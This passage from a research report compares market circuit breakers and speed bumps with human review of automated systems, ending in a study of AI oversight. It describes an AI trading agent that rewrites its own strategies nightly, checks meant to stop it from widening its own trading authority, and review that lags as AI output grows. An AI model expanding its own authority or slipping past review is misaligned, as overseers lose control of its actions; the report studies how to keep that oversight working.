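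The long quiet spell from 20 August to 13 October fits this explanation. The exchange had not changed the rule, so there is no more reason to blame the sidecar for the busy weeks that followed than to credit it for the calm.

A fairer test would compare the half hour after the sidecar was just triggered with the half hour after it was narrowly missed. The sidecar begins only if futures stay beyond 5 percent for a full minute. On some days they must have stayed there for just over a minute, and on others for only 50 seconds. The comparison would be imperfect, because a price that moves back after 50 seconds is already recovering, but it would be far better than counting activations. With more than 60 sidecars in one year, Korea now has enough cases to begin.

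Frequency matters more for human attention. The columnist 서 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, warns that investors may come to treat a device that goes off every other day as background noise. The same could happen on trading desks. When sidecars were rare, they gave staff a good reason to check what their programs were doing. In July 2026 they were a normal part of the working day, and anyone who ran a full check each time would soon have been tempted to skip it. News reports do not describe what firms' staff did during the five-minute pauses.

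Raising the threshold would make the signal rarer but delay the response. Lee also describes a different approach, used in Hong Kong. When a major share is about to trade too far from its price five minutes earlier, the exchange confines it to a price band for five minutes. Everyone can keep trading inside the band, so the rule does not favour traders who use one type of order over another. However, other shares and futures remain free to move.

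### Sterling loses its reference price

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell about 9 percent against the dollar and then quickly recovered much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (2017), which serves central banks, investigated the episode in *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016*.

Most currency trading takes place between banks and on private electronic platforms, and no authority can halt all of it. Currency futures on CME are a small part of the market, but anyone can see their price, and many trading programs use it to set quotes and check their risk. As sterling dropped, CME's automatic rules paused trading in the futures, but trading continued elsewhere without a current futures price.

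Suppose a program offers to buy sterling slightly below the futures price and to sell slightly above it. Futures trading then pauses at $1.20. A few seconds later, sterling might be worth $1.20 or $1.15, and the program can't tell which. Its owner would want it to widen its spread or stop quoting, and if many programs do so, sellers find almost no buyers. The investigators thought the pause may have contributed to the loss of liquidity in this way.

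The pause in futures trading was not considered the sole cause of sterling's fall. Sterling had begun to fall before the pause, at an hour when few people trade it. Some of the selling came from traders protecting options positions, and stop orders added more. The pause might have made the fall worse, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no way to know what would have happened that night without it.

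In a rare remark about oversight, the report also notes that the staff on duty at that hour in Asia had less experience of trading sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. A pause in futures gave them no extra time, because the market they were responsible for was still moving. It also removed one of the figures they would have used to judge whether the fall was real. People supervising a program need reliable information as much as time, and a halt in another market can take away some of that information without giving them more time.

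The five-second pause in E-mini futures on 6 May 2010 also stopped a futures market while related markets stayed open, but prices recovered afterwards. Much of the trading in the US market as a whole takes place in the E-mini, so the pause held back many of the main buyers and sellers at the same time. Sterling futures are a side market that provides a convenient price, so halting them removed that information but left most of the selling in place.

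### When one share stops and the others continue

Losing a price can also help if the price was misleading. In *Single stock circuit breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) measured how a trading halt in one large British company's shares affected trading in the shares of others during July and August 2011, when markets were falling sharply.

Halting a share reduced how far erratic and inefficient pricing spread from it to other shares when the market was falling, but increased it when the market was rising. A longer pause did not help the halted share itself, and when its price had fallen, a longer auction made trading worse afterwards.

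These results make sense if programs price each share partly by looking at similar ones. Suppose a large sale knocks one bank's shares down 8 percent, though nothing about the bank has changed. Programs that trade other banks' shares may lower their bids as if the whole industry were in trouble. A halt stops the misleading prices before that happens. But if the first bank really is in trouble, its falling price is useful information, and without it, traders in other banks' shares have to guess.

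The London and sterling cases are less contradictory than they look, because in both a halt removed a price that other traders were using. Whether this helped depended on how accurate the price was and whether those traders had a substitute. An automatic trigger detects only that the price has moved a long way, which is weak evidence of whether the price is accurate or traders have a substitute.

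The London study covers two unusual months, so the difference between falling and rising markets may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is evidence that partial halts sometimes contain trouble instead of pushing it into other markets.

### Where the activity goes

When a throttle covers only part of a market, trading tends to move to the part that remains open. New York's arbitrageurs could send clerks to the floor, and Korean funds can sell futures while their basket orders are delayed. During New York's slow mode in 2010, sell orders went to exchanges with fewer bids. In August 2015, investors who wanted to sell the whole market sold exchange-traded funds before many of the underlying shares had opened.

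When a throttle on one market sends orders to another, the harm depends mainly on the second market. A large one, as US index futures were in the 1990s, can absorb the extra orders, so the throttle changes little. If the second market is thin, the same orders can move prices much further than they would have without the throttle. A regulator who slows the busiest market may therefore send orders to the markets least able to handle them.

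Halting every market at once prevents traders from moving to one that is still open, but it gives them a stronger incentive to trade before the halt. Short, coordinated halts are probably the best compromise, because traders can't switch markets but don't have to wait long.

A partial halt can make things worse for a firm with a faulty program. Suppose the program is selling 1,000 shares a second across four exchanges, and one of them blocks its orders. The firm's routing software, as designed, sends everything to the other three. The firm loses money as fast as before, or faster if those exchanges have fewer buyers. Someone who watches only the blocked exchange will see the selling stop and may conclude that the fault is over.

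A limit at the point where orders leave the firm would stop the program on all four exchanges, but staff still have to check that every order passes through that point. If the program can also trade futures through another broker, those orders may bypass the limit.

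## Whether delays too short for people to use still help

A speed bump ends before a person can act, so any benefit must come from changing which program reaches the exchange's matching system first. The evidence is therefore about spreads, adverse selection and spending on speed. One betting exchange is a partial exception, because its delays are long enough for a person to react.

### The race to an old price

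When a share's price changes on one exchange, the news takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, as Judge Rosenbaum (2026) notes in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling on IEX. Until the news arrives, market makers' quotes on the other exchanges are out of date. Faster traders try to trade against these quotes before the market makers can withdraw them, a practice traders call latency arbitrage.

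Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.00 on one exchange, and the price elsewhere jumps to $50.05. A fast trader's order to buy at $50.00 arrives 210 microseconds after the jump, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 250 microseconds after it. The trader buys the shares, sells them elsewhere at $50.05 and makes $50 at the market maker's expense. The table shows how a 350-microsecond delay affects the outcome, depending on what the exchange delays.

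| What the exchange delays | Old quote disappears after | Trader's order takes effect after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 microseconds | 210 microseconds | The trader buys at $50.00 |
| Every message | 600 microseconds | 560 microseconds | The trader buys at $50.00 |
| Everything except cancellations | 250 microseconds | 560 microseconds | The trader finds no quote |
| Every message, but the exchange updates some quotes itself (IEX) | About 300 microseconds | 560 microseconds | The trader finds an offer at $50.05 |

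IEX delays orders by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Market makers' cancellations also pass through the coil, but price data from other exchanges do not. IEX's software uses those data to detect that a price is about to change, and moves certain quotes before the delayed orders arrive. The coil adds slightly more time than the slowest trip between the data centres, so IEX can often detect a price change before the orders reacting to it get through.

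Each race is worth little, but races are frequent. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites estimates by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill that races account for 22 percent of trading in the largest British shares and cost 0.42 basis points per trade, or $4.20 on a trade of $100,000. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of the losses, so the fastest firms mostly race one another. Other investors pay through wider spreads.

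### Auctions instead of a race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), whose proposal Aramian and Comerton-Forde review, blame the race on continuous trading. An exchange that handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, gives the whole prize to whoever is first, even by a microsecond. They propose replacing continuous trading with auctions at very short intervals. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and execute them together at a single price, much as exchanges do when they reopen trading in a share after a halt.

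Suppose there is an auction every tenth of a second, and the trader is again 40 microseconds faster than the market maker. If the price jumps in the middle of the interval, the market maker has plenty of time to cancel. The trader gains only if the jump comes so late that the order makes the deadline and the cancellation misses it. The jump would have to fall within a particular 40 microseconds out of 100,000, a chance of one in 2,500. Even then, the trader has to outbid any other fast traders who make the deadline, which pushes the price towards $50.05 and removes most of the profit. Firms would then have less reason to pay for speed and more reason to offer a good price.

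Aquilina and colleagues estimate that effective spreads, which measure what traders actually pay, would be 17 percent lower in a hypothetical market without these races. Some European exchanges run frequent auctions, but these differ in design from the ones Budish and colleagues proposed and have attracted little trading.

### Who escapes the delay

As the table shows, a delay that applies to every message doesn't change the race between traders. Making the delay random doesn't help, because traders can send many copies of the same order in the hope that one gets through quickly. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from one to three milliseconds, a single order waits two milliseconds on average, while the fastest of ten copies waits about 1.2.

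Khapko and Zoican (2021) tested delays in a laboratory market where participants chose how much to invest in speed. When market makers could cancel their orders without the delay, investment fell by 20 percent. When the delay applied to everyone, investment did not change, and it made no difference whether the delay was fixed or random. Most of the investment remained even under the more effective design, perhaps because the first order through the delay still beats the second.

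In *Asymmetric speed bumps*, Baldauf and Mollner (2019) make the theoretical case for exempting cancellations from delays. In their model, an investor who has researched a company sends orders to several exchanges, and fast traders see the first trade and rush to take the remaining quotes. These traders profit from the investor's research, which makes research less rewarding, so investors do less of it and prices become less informative. If the exchange delays everything except cancellations, fast traders always arrive too late to take those quotes.

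However, the market maker can also see the first trade and withdraw its other quotes before the investor reaches them. Baldauf and Mollner consider this acceptable because it protects market makers from losses and so narrows spreads. They concede that fast market makers benefit first, but expect competition to force them to pass the gains on as better prices. The main question for the studies of real exchanges is whether that happens.

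### IEX: lower costs, but a mixed cause

In 2016 IEX changed from a private trading venue to a full stock exchange and moved shares onto the exchange in alphabetical order. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compares shares that had already moved with shares that had not. This is a good design because a company's place in the alphabet should be unrelated to how its shares trade.

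Trading costs fell on average, and fell further for shares that had traded more on IEX in the past. Adverse selection also fell. Le Moign reports that Hu estimated spreads fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3 percent. The results on how well prices reflected information were mixed.

It is less clear that the delay caused the improvement. Baldauf and Mollner date IEX's delay to 2013, so it was not new in 2016. The main change in 2016 was to IEX's legal status, since other exchanges now had to respect its best quotes. Hu's comparison therefore shows the effect of adding an exchange with a speed bump, and can't isolate the effect of the speed bump itself. IEX also handled only about 2 percent of US share trading at the time.

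### TSX Alpha: market makers who step aside

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds on 21 September 2015. Traders who paid a higher fee could enter and cancel limit orders without the delay if the orders were large enough and could not trade immediately.

Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges each show 1,000 on offer at $20.00. The fund's software sends an order to all three at once. The orders trade immediately on the first two exchanges, while the order to the third, Alpha, is held for a random delay. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the two trades, guesses that someone is buying a large number of shares and cancels its offer. The fund has to pay more for its last 1,000 shares. If the delay were fixed, the software could send Alpha's order early so that all three took effect together, but it can't do this reliably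 when the delay is random.

Chen, Foley and colleagues found this pattern across the Canadian market in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017). Once orders began to arrive on any exchange, market makers withdrew about two-thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha, up from about 15 percent before the change. Institutional trading on Alpha fell by half. Adverse selection fell by 0.6 cents a share on Alpha and rose by 0.3 cents on other exchanges, which now received more of the large orders that move prices. Spreads across the whole market widened by about 0.2 cents. A 2016 draft of the paper reported that orders that traded on more than one exchange made up 53 percent of Canadian volume, so the problem affected a large part of the market.

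Alpha also changed its fees on the same day and began paying traders who accepted an existing quote. To separate the two changes, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees and no delay. The two exchanges performed alike when Alpha had no delay-exempt quotes on display, and differed sharply when it did. Fast market makers earned over a cent more per share on Alpha than on CX-2, while slower traders did worse on Alpha. This is strong evidence that the delay itself redistributed money to the fastest firms.

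The Canadian regulator's report of January 2018 was more favourable. It found no increase in costs across the market, according to Greenwich Associates, a consultancy that supports such delays. Orders on Alpha cost slightly more, but they were larger and more likely to be filled. The regulator could not separate the delay's effects from those of Alpha's other changes. Aramian and Comerton-Forde review a study of the redesign by Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2022), who found a slight improvement across the market and attribute it to more trading by small investors on Alpha.

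Part of the disagreement may come from who used Alpha after the change. A small investor's order usually goes to one exchange, so it gives market makers no warning and no reason to withdraw. If small investors moved to Alpha and institutions left, the average order there would be more likely to be filled, even though large orders split between exchanges did worse. That would explain the better fill rates, but not why one study found wider spreads across the market and the others did not.

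### Eurex: gains on the exchange next door

In June 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began a three-millisecond delay on orders for French share options that would trade immediately. The delay did not apply to cancellations or to orders that joined the order book. Le Moign compared trades on Eurex with trades on its rival Euronext, which had no delay, for five months before the change and seven months after. Of the 105 companies whose options traded that year, 63 had options on both exchanges.

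Quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9 percent overall, but effective spreads fell by only 0.6 percent. For options available on both Eurex and Euronext, spreads on Eurex fell by 8.5 percent and the number of contracts on offer rose by 17.3 percent. Euronext also improved, with spreads falling by 7.2 percent and contracts on offer rising by 23.7 percent.

Le Moign suggests that fast traders moved to Euronext and competed harder there. Something else may have made French options cheaper to trade in 2019, in which case the delay helped less than it appears to have. For options that traded only on Eurex, Le Moign's more detailed comparison found fewer of the high-frequency traders the delay was aimed at, but no other effect. Prices therefore seem to have improved only where Eurex had a competitor. Eurex was satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

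### Why the results differ

The exchanges differ in who can use the exemption. On Alpha, a market maker had to react in under a millisecond to use it, so the delay gave a further advantage to firms that were already fast. IEX updates the quotes itself, so a market maker with slower computers gets the same protection as a fast one. The studies therefore cover two different policies, although both have the same name.

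The length of the delay matters too. IEX's delay of 350 microseconds is just long enough for news of a price change elsewhere to arrive. Alpha's delay is random and three to nine times as long. The extra length gives market makers more time to watch a large order arrive on other exchanges, and the randomness prevents the buyer from planning around the delay.

Results also depend on where else orders can go. A theoretical model by Brolley and Cimon (2020) predicts that fast traders will leave the delayed exchange for one without a delay, and that spreads will narrow on the delayed exchange and widen on the other. Adverse selection shifted this way in Canada, but spreads on Euronext narrowed. Exchanges fear losing the fast traders' business. The European exchange Aquis went further than a speed bump in 2016 by banning firms that trade with their own money from taking other people's quotes.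 Qu (2023) found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11 percent. Aquis later lifted the ban because without those firms' orders there was less trading and customers waited longer.

In the US, traders can't easily avoid a delayed exchange when it shows the best price, because other exchanges generally have to send orders there. The SEC has proposed abolishing this rule for shares, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. If it does, traders would be freer to ignore an exchange whose quotes tend to disappear, and a badly designed speed bump would do less harm to everyone else.

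### The fight over IEX's options exchange

The largest recent dispute concerns options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price. US exchanges list about 1.5 million different options, compared with 11,000 stocks. When one stock's price moves, a market maker may have to update its prices for hundreds or thousands of options, and faster traders can profit from any it is slow to update.

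In January 2025, IEX proposed an options exchange with its 350-microsecond delay, and the SEC approved it that September. The exchange's software monitors eleven other exchanges. When it detects that a price is about to move against a market maker who has opted in, it cancels or updates the market maker's quote. It leaves the quote unchanged if the move would favour the market maker.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm that handles about 30 percent of US share options volume, asked a court to overturn the approval. It argued that the one-sided protection was unfair and that the SEC had not shown that latency arbitrage exists in options. "This rule discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants," its lawyer told the judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

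The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Rosenbaum wrote that the law forbids only unfair discrimination, and that the SEC could reasonably expect other investors to benefit from better quotes. IEX had estimated that the protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options it could be as much as 0.2 percent, or 47 seconds.

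The ruling is weak evidence that the delay works. The court only had to decide whether the SEC's view was reasonable, and the SEC relied on its experience with shares and on letters from firms with an interest in the outcome. Five market makers described latency arbitrage as a costly problem. One said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses, and another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. Citadel, which profits from being fast, had an equally strong interest in opposing the delay.

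The evidence is better for shares. In an earlier case, a court found that 24 percent of trading on IEX took place during the 0.007 percent of the day when its software detected an unstable price. That is less than two seconds a day, and ordinary investors could hardly have traded so often in that time by chance. IEX could not produce similar figures for options because its options exchange had not yet opened. That exchange began trading on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearinghouse for US options, so researchers can now begin comparing options there with the same options elsewhere.

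### Betfair's delay of several seconds

The betting exchange Betfair, where customers bet against one another, delays bets on events in progress by several seconds. As in share trading, customers race to take or cancel outdated offers, but the race is slow enough for people to take part. Suppose a spectator at a tennis match sees a player get injured and immediately bets against her. Someone at home has offered odds on the player and is watching a broadcast that runs four seconds late. Without a delay, the spectator takes the old odds before the viewer knows about the injury. If Betfair holds the bet for six seconds but lets the viewer cancel immediately, the viewer has two seconds to withdraw the offer, which is enough for someone who is watching closely and ready to cancel.

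Brown and Yang (2015), in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality*, found that when Betfair lengthened its delays, spreads narrowed, customers offered more money at the best odds, and the number of orders and the volume of betting rose. Exchanges usually fear that a delay will drive business away, but Betfair's customers probably had fewer other places to bet than share traders have to trade.

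The study comes closest in this field to providing evidence about human action, but it still measures market quality. Many of Betfair's customers use programs, and spreads would narrow whether a person or a program withdrew the old odds. A viewer who cancels an offer after an injury also has a much simpler task than a supervisor, because the news is on the screen and the only sensible response is to cancel.

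### What a delay does to a faulty program

None of these delays gives a supervisor useful time. Most are too short, and a speed bump makes each order arrive later without reducing the number of orders a program can send. If an exchange delays every order by 350 microseconds, a program that sends 1,000 orders a second still has 1,000 orders arriving every second.

A faulty order router lost Knight Capital $460 million in 2012, at about $10.2 million a minute. If every exchange had delayed Knight's orders by 350 microseconds and cancelled those still waiting when staff stopped the router, Knight would have saved about $60. A five-second delay would have saved about $850,000. Delays slow a faulty program down only if it waits for the result of one order before sending the next. If a program normally takes 100 microseconds to send an order and get the result, IEX's 350-microsecond delay would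 raise that to 450, and the program would send fewer than a quarter as many orders.

Speed bumps may help oversight indirectly by removing a reason for firms to skip safety checks on their orders. In the example of the $50 race, the trader wins by 40 microseconds. A safety check that took 50 microseconds would make the trader lose, so the firm has a reason to leave it out. On an exchange that protects old quotes, the order fails with or without the check, so the firm loses nothing by adding it. The fall in spending on speed in Khapko and Zoican's laboratory experiment suggests that firms would respond to this incentive, but the experiment did not test whether anyone added safety checks.

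To be useful to a supervisor, a delay would have to be long enough for the supervisor to be alerted and respond, and the firm would have to be able to cancel its waiting orders. Citigroup's trader needed about three and a half minutes to cancel the mistaken basket after noticing it. If an exchange held every order that long, people would be trading on decisions they had made several minutes earlier, at prices that might no longer make sense.

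## Whether extra time improves people's checks on automated decisions

Market data rarely show how supervisors use the extra time they have when automated agents are slowed. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people work alongside automated systems of different speeds, and from workplace records of how people reviewed an AI system's work.

### Trading against slower programs

If slower programs are easier to follow, people should trade better against them than against fast ones. *Too Fast Too Furious*, by Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, tested this in 2011 with seven laboratory markets at the University of Bristol. In each market, six students and six programs traded with one another for 20 minutes. The programs acted every tenth of a second in three markets and every ten seconds in the other four.

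The students earned 90.6 percent of the profit theoretically available to them when the programs were fast, and 96.3 percent when the programs were slow. The programs' results did not differ significantly. Cartlidge and colleagues suggested that the students could take a slow program's actions into account when they planned their trades, but that fast programs confused them or they didn't notice them.

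This result, which supported throttles, did not hold up. Cartlidge and Cliff reported a year later in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* that a bug in the trading programs had affected the earlier experiments. They fixed it and ran 24 new markets, 23 of them usable, with programs that acted every 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. People earned between 97 and 98 percent of the available profit at every speed.

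Speed did affect who traded with whom. If people and programs had mixed freely, about half of all trades would have been between two people or between two programs. The share was 58.5 percent with the fastest programs and 47.5 percent with the slowest. This partly supports Johnson and colleagues' idea that programs trade only with each other once they act too fast for people to respond. People traded with the programs more when the programs were slower, but did not trade noticeably better.

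The experiment may understate the effect of slowing the programs. Programs set to pause for ten seconds still resumed whenever a new order or trade appeared, so even the slowest could sometimes react at once.

Slower programs can also perform better. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) compared programs that made an offer about once a second with ones that made an offer about every five seconds. In lopsided markets, such as those with only one seller, both the slow programs and human participants outperformed the fast programs.

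In all these experiments, people competed with the programs rather than supervising them. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, came closer to supervision by letting participants launch, halt and replace their own trading programs at any time, in a type of market that reliably produces price bubbles. According to the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, the bubbles were as large and as frequent as when people traded only by hand. Flash crashes also occurred early on, which did not happen with manual trading. Being able to stop the programs did not prevent these crashes, though the participants were trying to make money and had no particular reason to keep prices orderly.

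### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People who have to wait may reject more of a machine's bad suggestions either because they have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or because they have become more suspicious of all suggestions.

Any test of a delay has to count the sound proposals people reject as well as the faulty ones they catch. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 proposals, 80 sound and 20 faulty. Without a delay, she approves all the sound ones and rejects five of the faulty ones. With a delay, she rejects ten of the faulty ones. If she still approves every sound proposal, her judgement has improved. But if she also rejects 27 sound ones, she has done no better than if she had randomly rejected a third of the proposals she approved without the delay.

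Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found evidence that people judge an algorithm's accuracy better when it responds slowly. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, describes a series of such experiments, in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. If the delay had only made them suspicious, they would have followed both less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. However, the effect was weaker for bad algorithms, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

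A 2021 online experiment had more mixed results. In it, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the advice, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

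| | No advice | Immediate advice | Delayed or withheld advice (three designs combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42 percent | 56 percent | 57 percent |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 percent | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 percent | 48 percent |

Making people wait or act before they saw the AI's advice helped them catch more of its mistakes, but they still did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people who had no advice. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they probably did slightly worse on the questions the AI got right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, so part of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion of all advice.

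The experiment is weak evidence that waiting itself helps, because the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Answering first may help for a different reason than a 30-second wait, because it gives people their own answer to compare with the machine's.

What people do during a delay may matter more than its length. In an online experiment with 1,748 people, a time delay did not measurably improve performance on a test of reflective thinking, but asking people to justify their decisions did. Requiring a supervisor to write down why a program should restart may therefore help more than a countdown. This fits the laboratory tests of halts, in which people benefited when they could learn something reliable during the halt.

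A delay can also make people trust a machine more without good reason. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes a 2026 experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as drafting text and evaluating decisions, with answers arriving after two, nine or 20 seconds. Participants rated the slower answers as more useful and intelligent, even though the content was the same, according to the student newspaper WSN (2026). These ratings don't measure whether people caught more mistakes, but someone supervising a deliberately slowed AI agent could also mistake the delay for a sign of care. The effect may depend on the task, since in other research slow responses reduced people's trust in algorithms that made predictions.

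### A trading agent that needed approval

Laboratory tasks last a few minutes and have known answers. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a longer and messier case, an AI agent that trades US shares and options at real prices with pretend money. Each night the agent reviews its day and proposes changes to its trading strategies. Automatic checks can block changes that would, for example, give the agent more authority to trade without permission. Zhang, who operates the agent, supervised these nightly proposals in two ways.

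From 11 to 27 August 2026, each proposal had to wait for the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed the other two. The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes, and the slowest took more than three days because of a weekend.

Both vetoed proposals had passed the automatic checks. In each, the agent proposed buying a chip company's shares near the current price after a rise, while the operator expected the price to fall back. The record shows that the operator used their own judgement, but it does not show that the judgement was right.

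One of the proposals the operator approved corrected a real error, which the agent had found itself. The agent's strategy for Nvidia shares recorded position sizes as decimals, so 0.2 meant 20 percent of the portfolio. But someone had entered a 12 percent limit as 12, which the system would read as 1,200 percent, so the limit could never take effect.

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the agent's nightly changes took effect without approval, usually within about two minutes. The agent made 56 of these changes, and the automatic checks blocked none. It also added 19 trading rules. The operator removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the agent added them.

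Zhang reasonably interprets these removals as oversight that happened later instead of disappearing. But in the first period, an unwanted change had no effect while it waited for a decision, whereas in the second, an unwanted rule could generate trades for a week or more before anyone removed it. Prior approval might not have stopped all 11 rules, since the operator may have removed some while reorganising a strategy, and might have approved others at first and reversed the decision later.

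During the same five weeks, changes that the agent proposed in chats with the operator still needed approval. The operator approved 53 of these 57 changes and rejected one, while newer drafts replaced the other three. The high approval rate could mean that the operator was barely checking, or that the operator had asked for most of the changes. Counts of approvals can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to slip known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

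More time would not have solved some of the worst problems. Four strategies went unmonitored for days, with their protection against large losses switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. Another time, a screen displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade, misleading the operator for 17 hours. The operator eventually noticed both problems and changed the displays. More time would not have helped Knight Capital either, because its staff never read the warnings.

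Zhang does not claim that either way of supervising the agent was safer. The study had one operator, who also judged the results, and the market changed between the two periods. People might also check proposals more carefully, or more nervously, if real money were at stake.

### When output grows faster than review

The AllPath operator had only six proposals to judge in two and a half weeks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a case with far more. It covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

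By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The table applies these shares to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

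| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | About 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | About 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | About 99 |

People were reviewing more code, but the amount that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Because the first number held steady, it suggests that reviewers had a limited capacity for detailed checking and that giving them more work did not increase it, although some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading.

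The company replaced the missing human reviews mainly with AI reviews, whose share of pull requests rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This may be because the missing human reviews would not have caught much, or because the harm takes a form that reversals don't measure, such as code that is hard to maintain. People may also find fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage.

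The company could also undo a bad code change later, which a trading firm can't do with a completed trade.

Public software projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30 percent of the changes from accounts that ran fleets of AI agents. Agents probably don't explain the whole difference, because only about 50 percent of the changes from those same accounts were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

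Giving reviewers AI tools does not seem to remove the difficulty of handling so many changes either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews, but it found no evidence that AI review eliminates this difficulty. Interviews suggest that the growing volume of changes leads many developers to use AI for review.

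### Two hundred changes an hour

Suppose an AI agent makes 200 changes an hour, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check one properly, so she can check 20 an hour. One change in 100 is harmful, and she catches 80 percent of the harmful changes she checks. Changes take effect whether or not she has checked them, unless the company requires approval.

| Arrangement | Changes made per hour | Changes checked per hour | Harmful changes missed per hour | Harmful changes missed per 200 made |
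|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, random sample | 200 | 20 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Half speed, random sample | 100 | 20 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| Slowed to the reviewer's pace | 20 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Full speed, riskiest changes checked first | 200 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Full speed, ten reviewers | 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slowed to the reviewer's pace, approval without checking | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

Halving the agent's speed more than halves the number of harmful changes missed each hour, mostly because the agent makes half as many changes. The number missed per 200 changes falls only from 1.84 to 1.68, because the reviewer still checks just a fifth of them. The large gain comes when the agent is slow enough for her to check every change. In practice, the company would need to set the limit a little below 20 changes an hour, since some checks take longer than three minutes.

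That limit cuts the agent's output by nine-tenths. Ten reviewers would give each change the same protection without reducing output, but the company would have to find and pay nine more people who understand the work.

Delaying each change by ten minutes would not help much. After the first ten minutes, changes would still take effect at 200 an hour, and the reviewer could still check only 20 of them. The delay would let her cancel a bad change before it took effect, but only if it was one she checked. An exchange's speed bump has the same weakness.

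The company could instead require approval for every change and leave the agent at full speed. The queue would grow by 180 changes an hour. After an eight-hour day, 1,440 changes would be waiting, and the reviewer would need another 72 hours to check them. Many would be out of date by the time she reached them. To keep up with the agent, she would have to spend 18 seconds on each change instead of three minutes, and she would probably start approving them without reading.

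Sampling catches repeated faults more reliably than single bad changes. A random sample of 20 gives the reviewer only an 8 percent chance of catching any particular harmful change. But if a new bug starts affecting 5 percent of the agent's changes, she has a 56 percent chance of catching at least one within an hour and an 80 percent chance within two. She can then stop the agent and look for the cause. Sampling is reasonable when the company can reverse the damage, but it is a poor defence against a single change that could ruin the company.

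The reviewer makes better use of the same three minutes if she checks the riskiest changes. Under the table's assumption that an automatic filter puts half of all harmful changes among the 20 she sees, she catches five times as many as she would in a random sample. But if the filter overlooks a type of fault, she will never see it, so she should also spend part of her time on changes chosen at random.

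Extra time doesn't improve oversight if the reviewer approves changes without checking them. Slowing the agent from 200 changes an hour to 20 would reduce harmful changes from two an hour to 0.2, but only because the agent was doing less. Over 200 changes, the same two harmful ones would still take effect, in ten hours instead of one.

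## How far the market evidence applies to AI agents

Some people who work on AI safety want to apply throttles from financial markets to AI agents. Their proposals differ in what would trigger a stop and what would have to happen before the agents could restart.

### Circuit breakers and delays for agents

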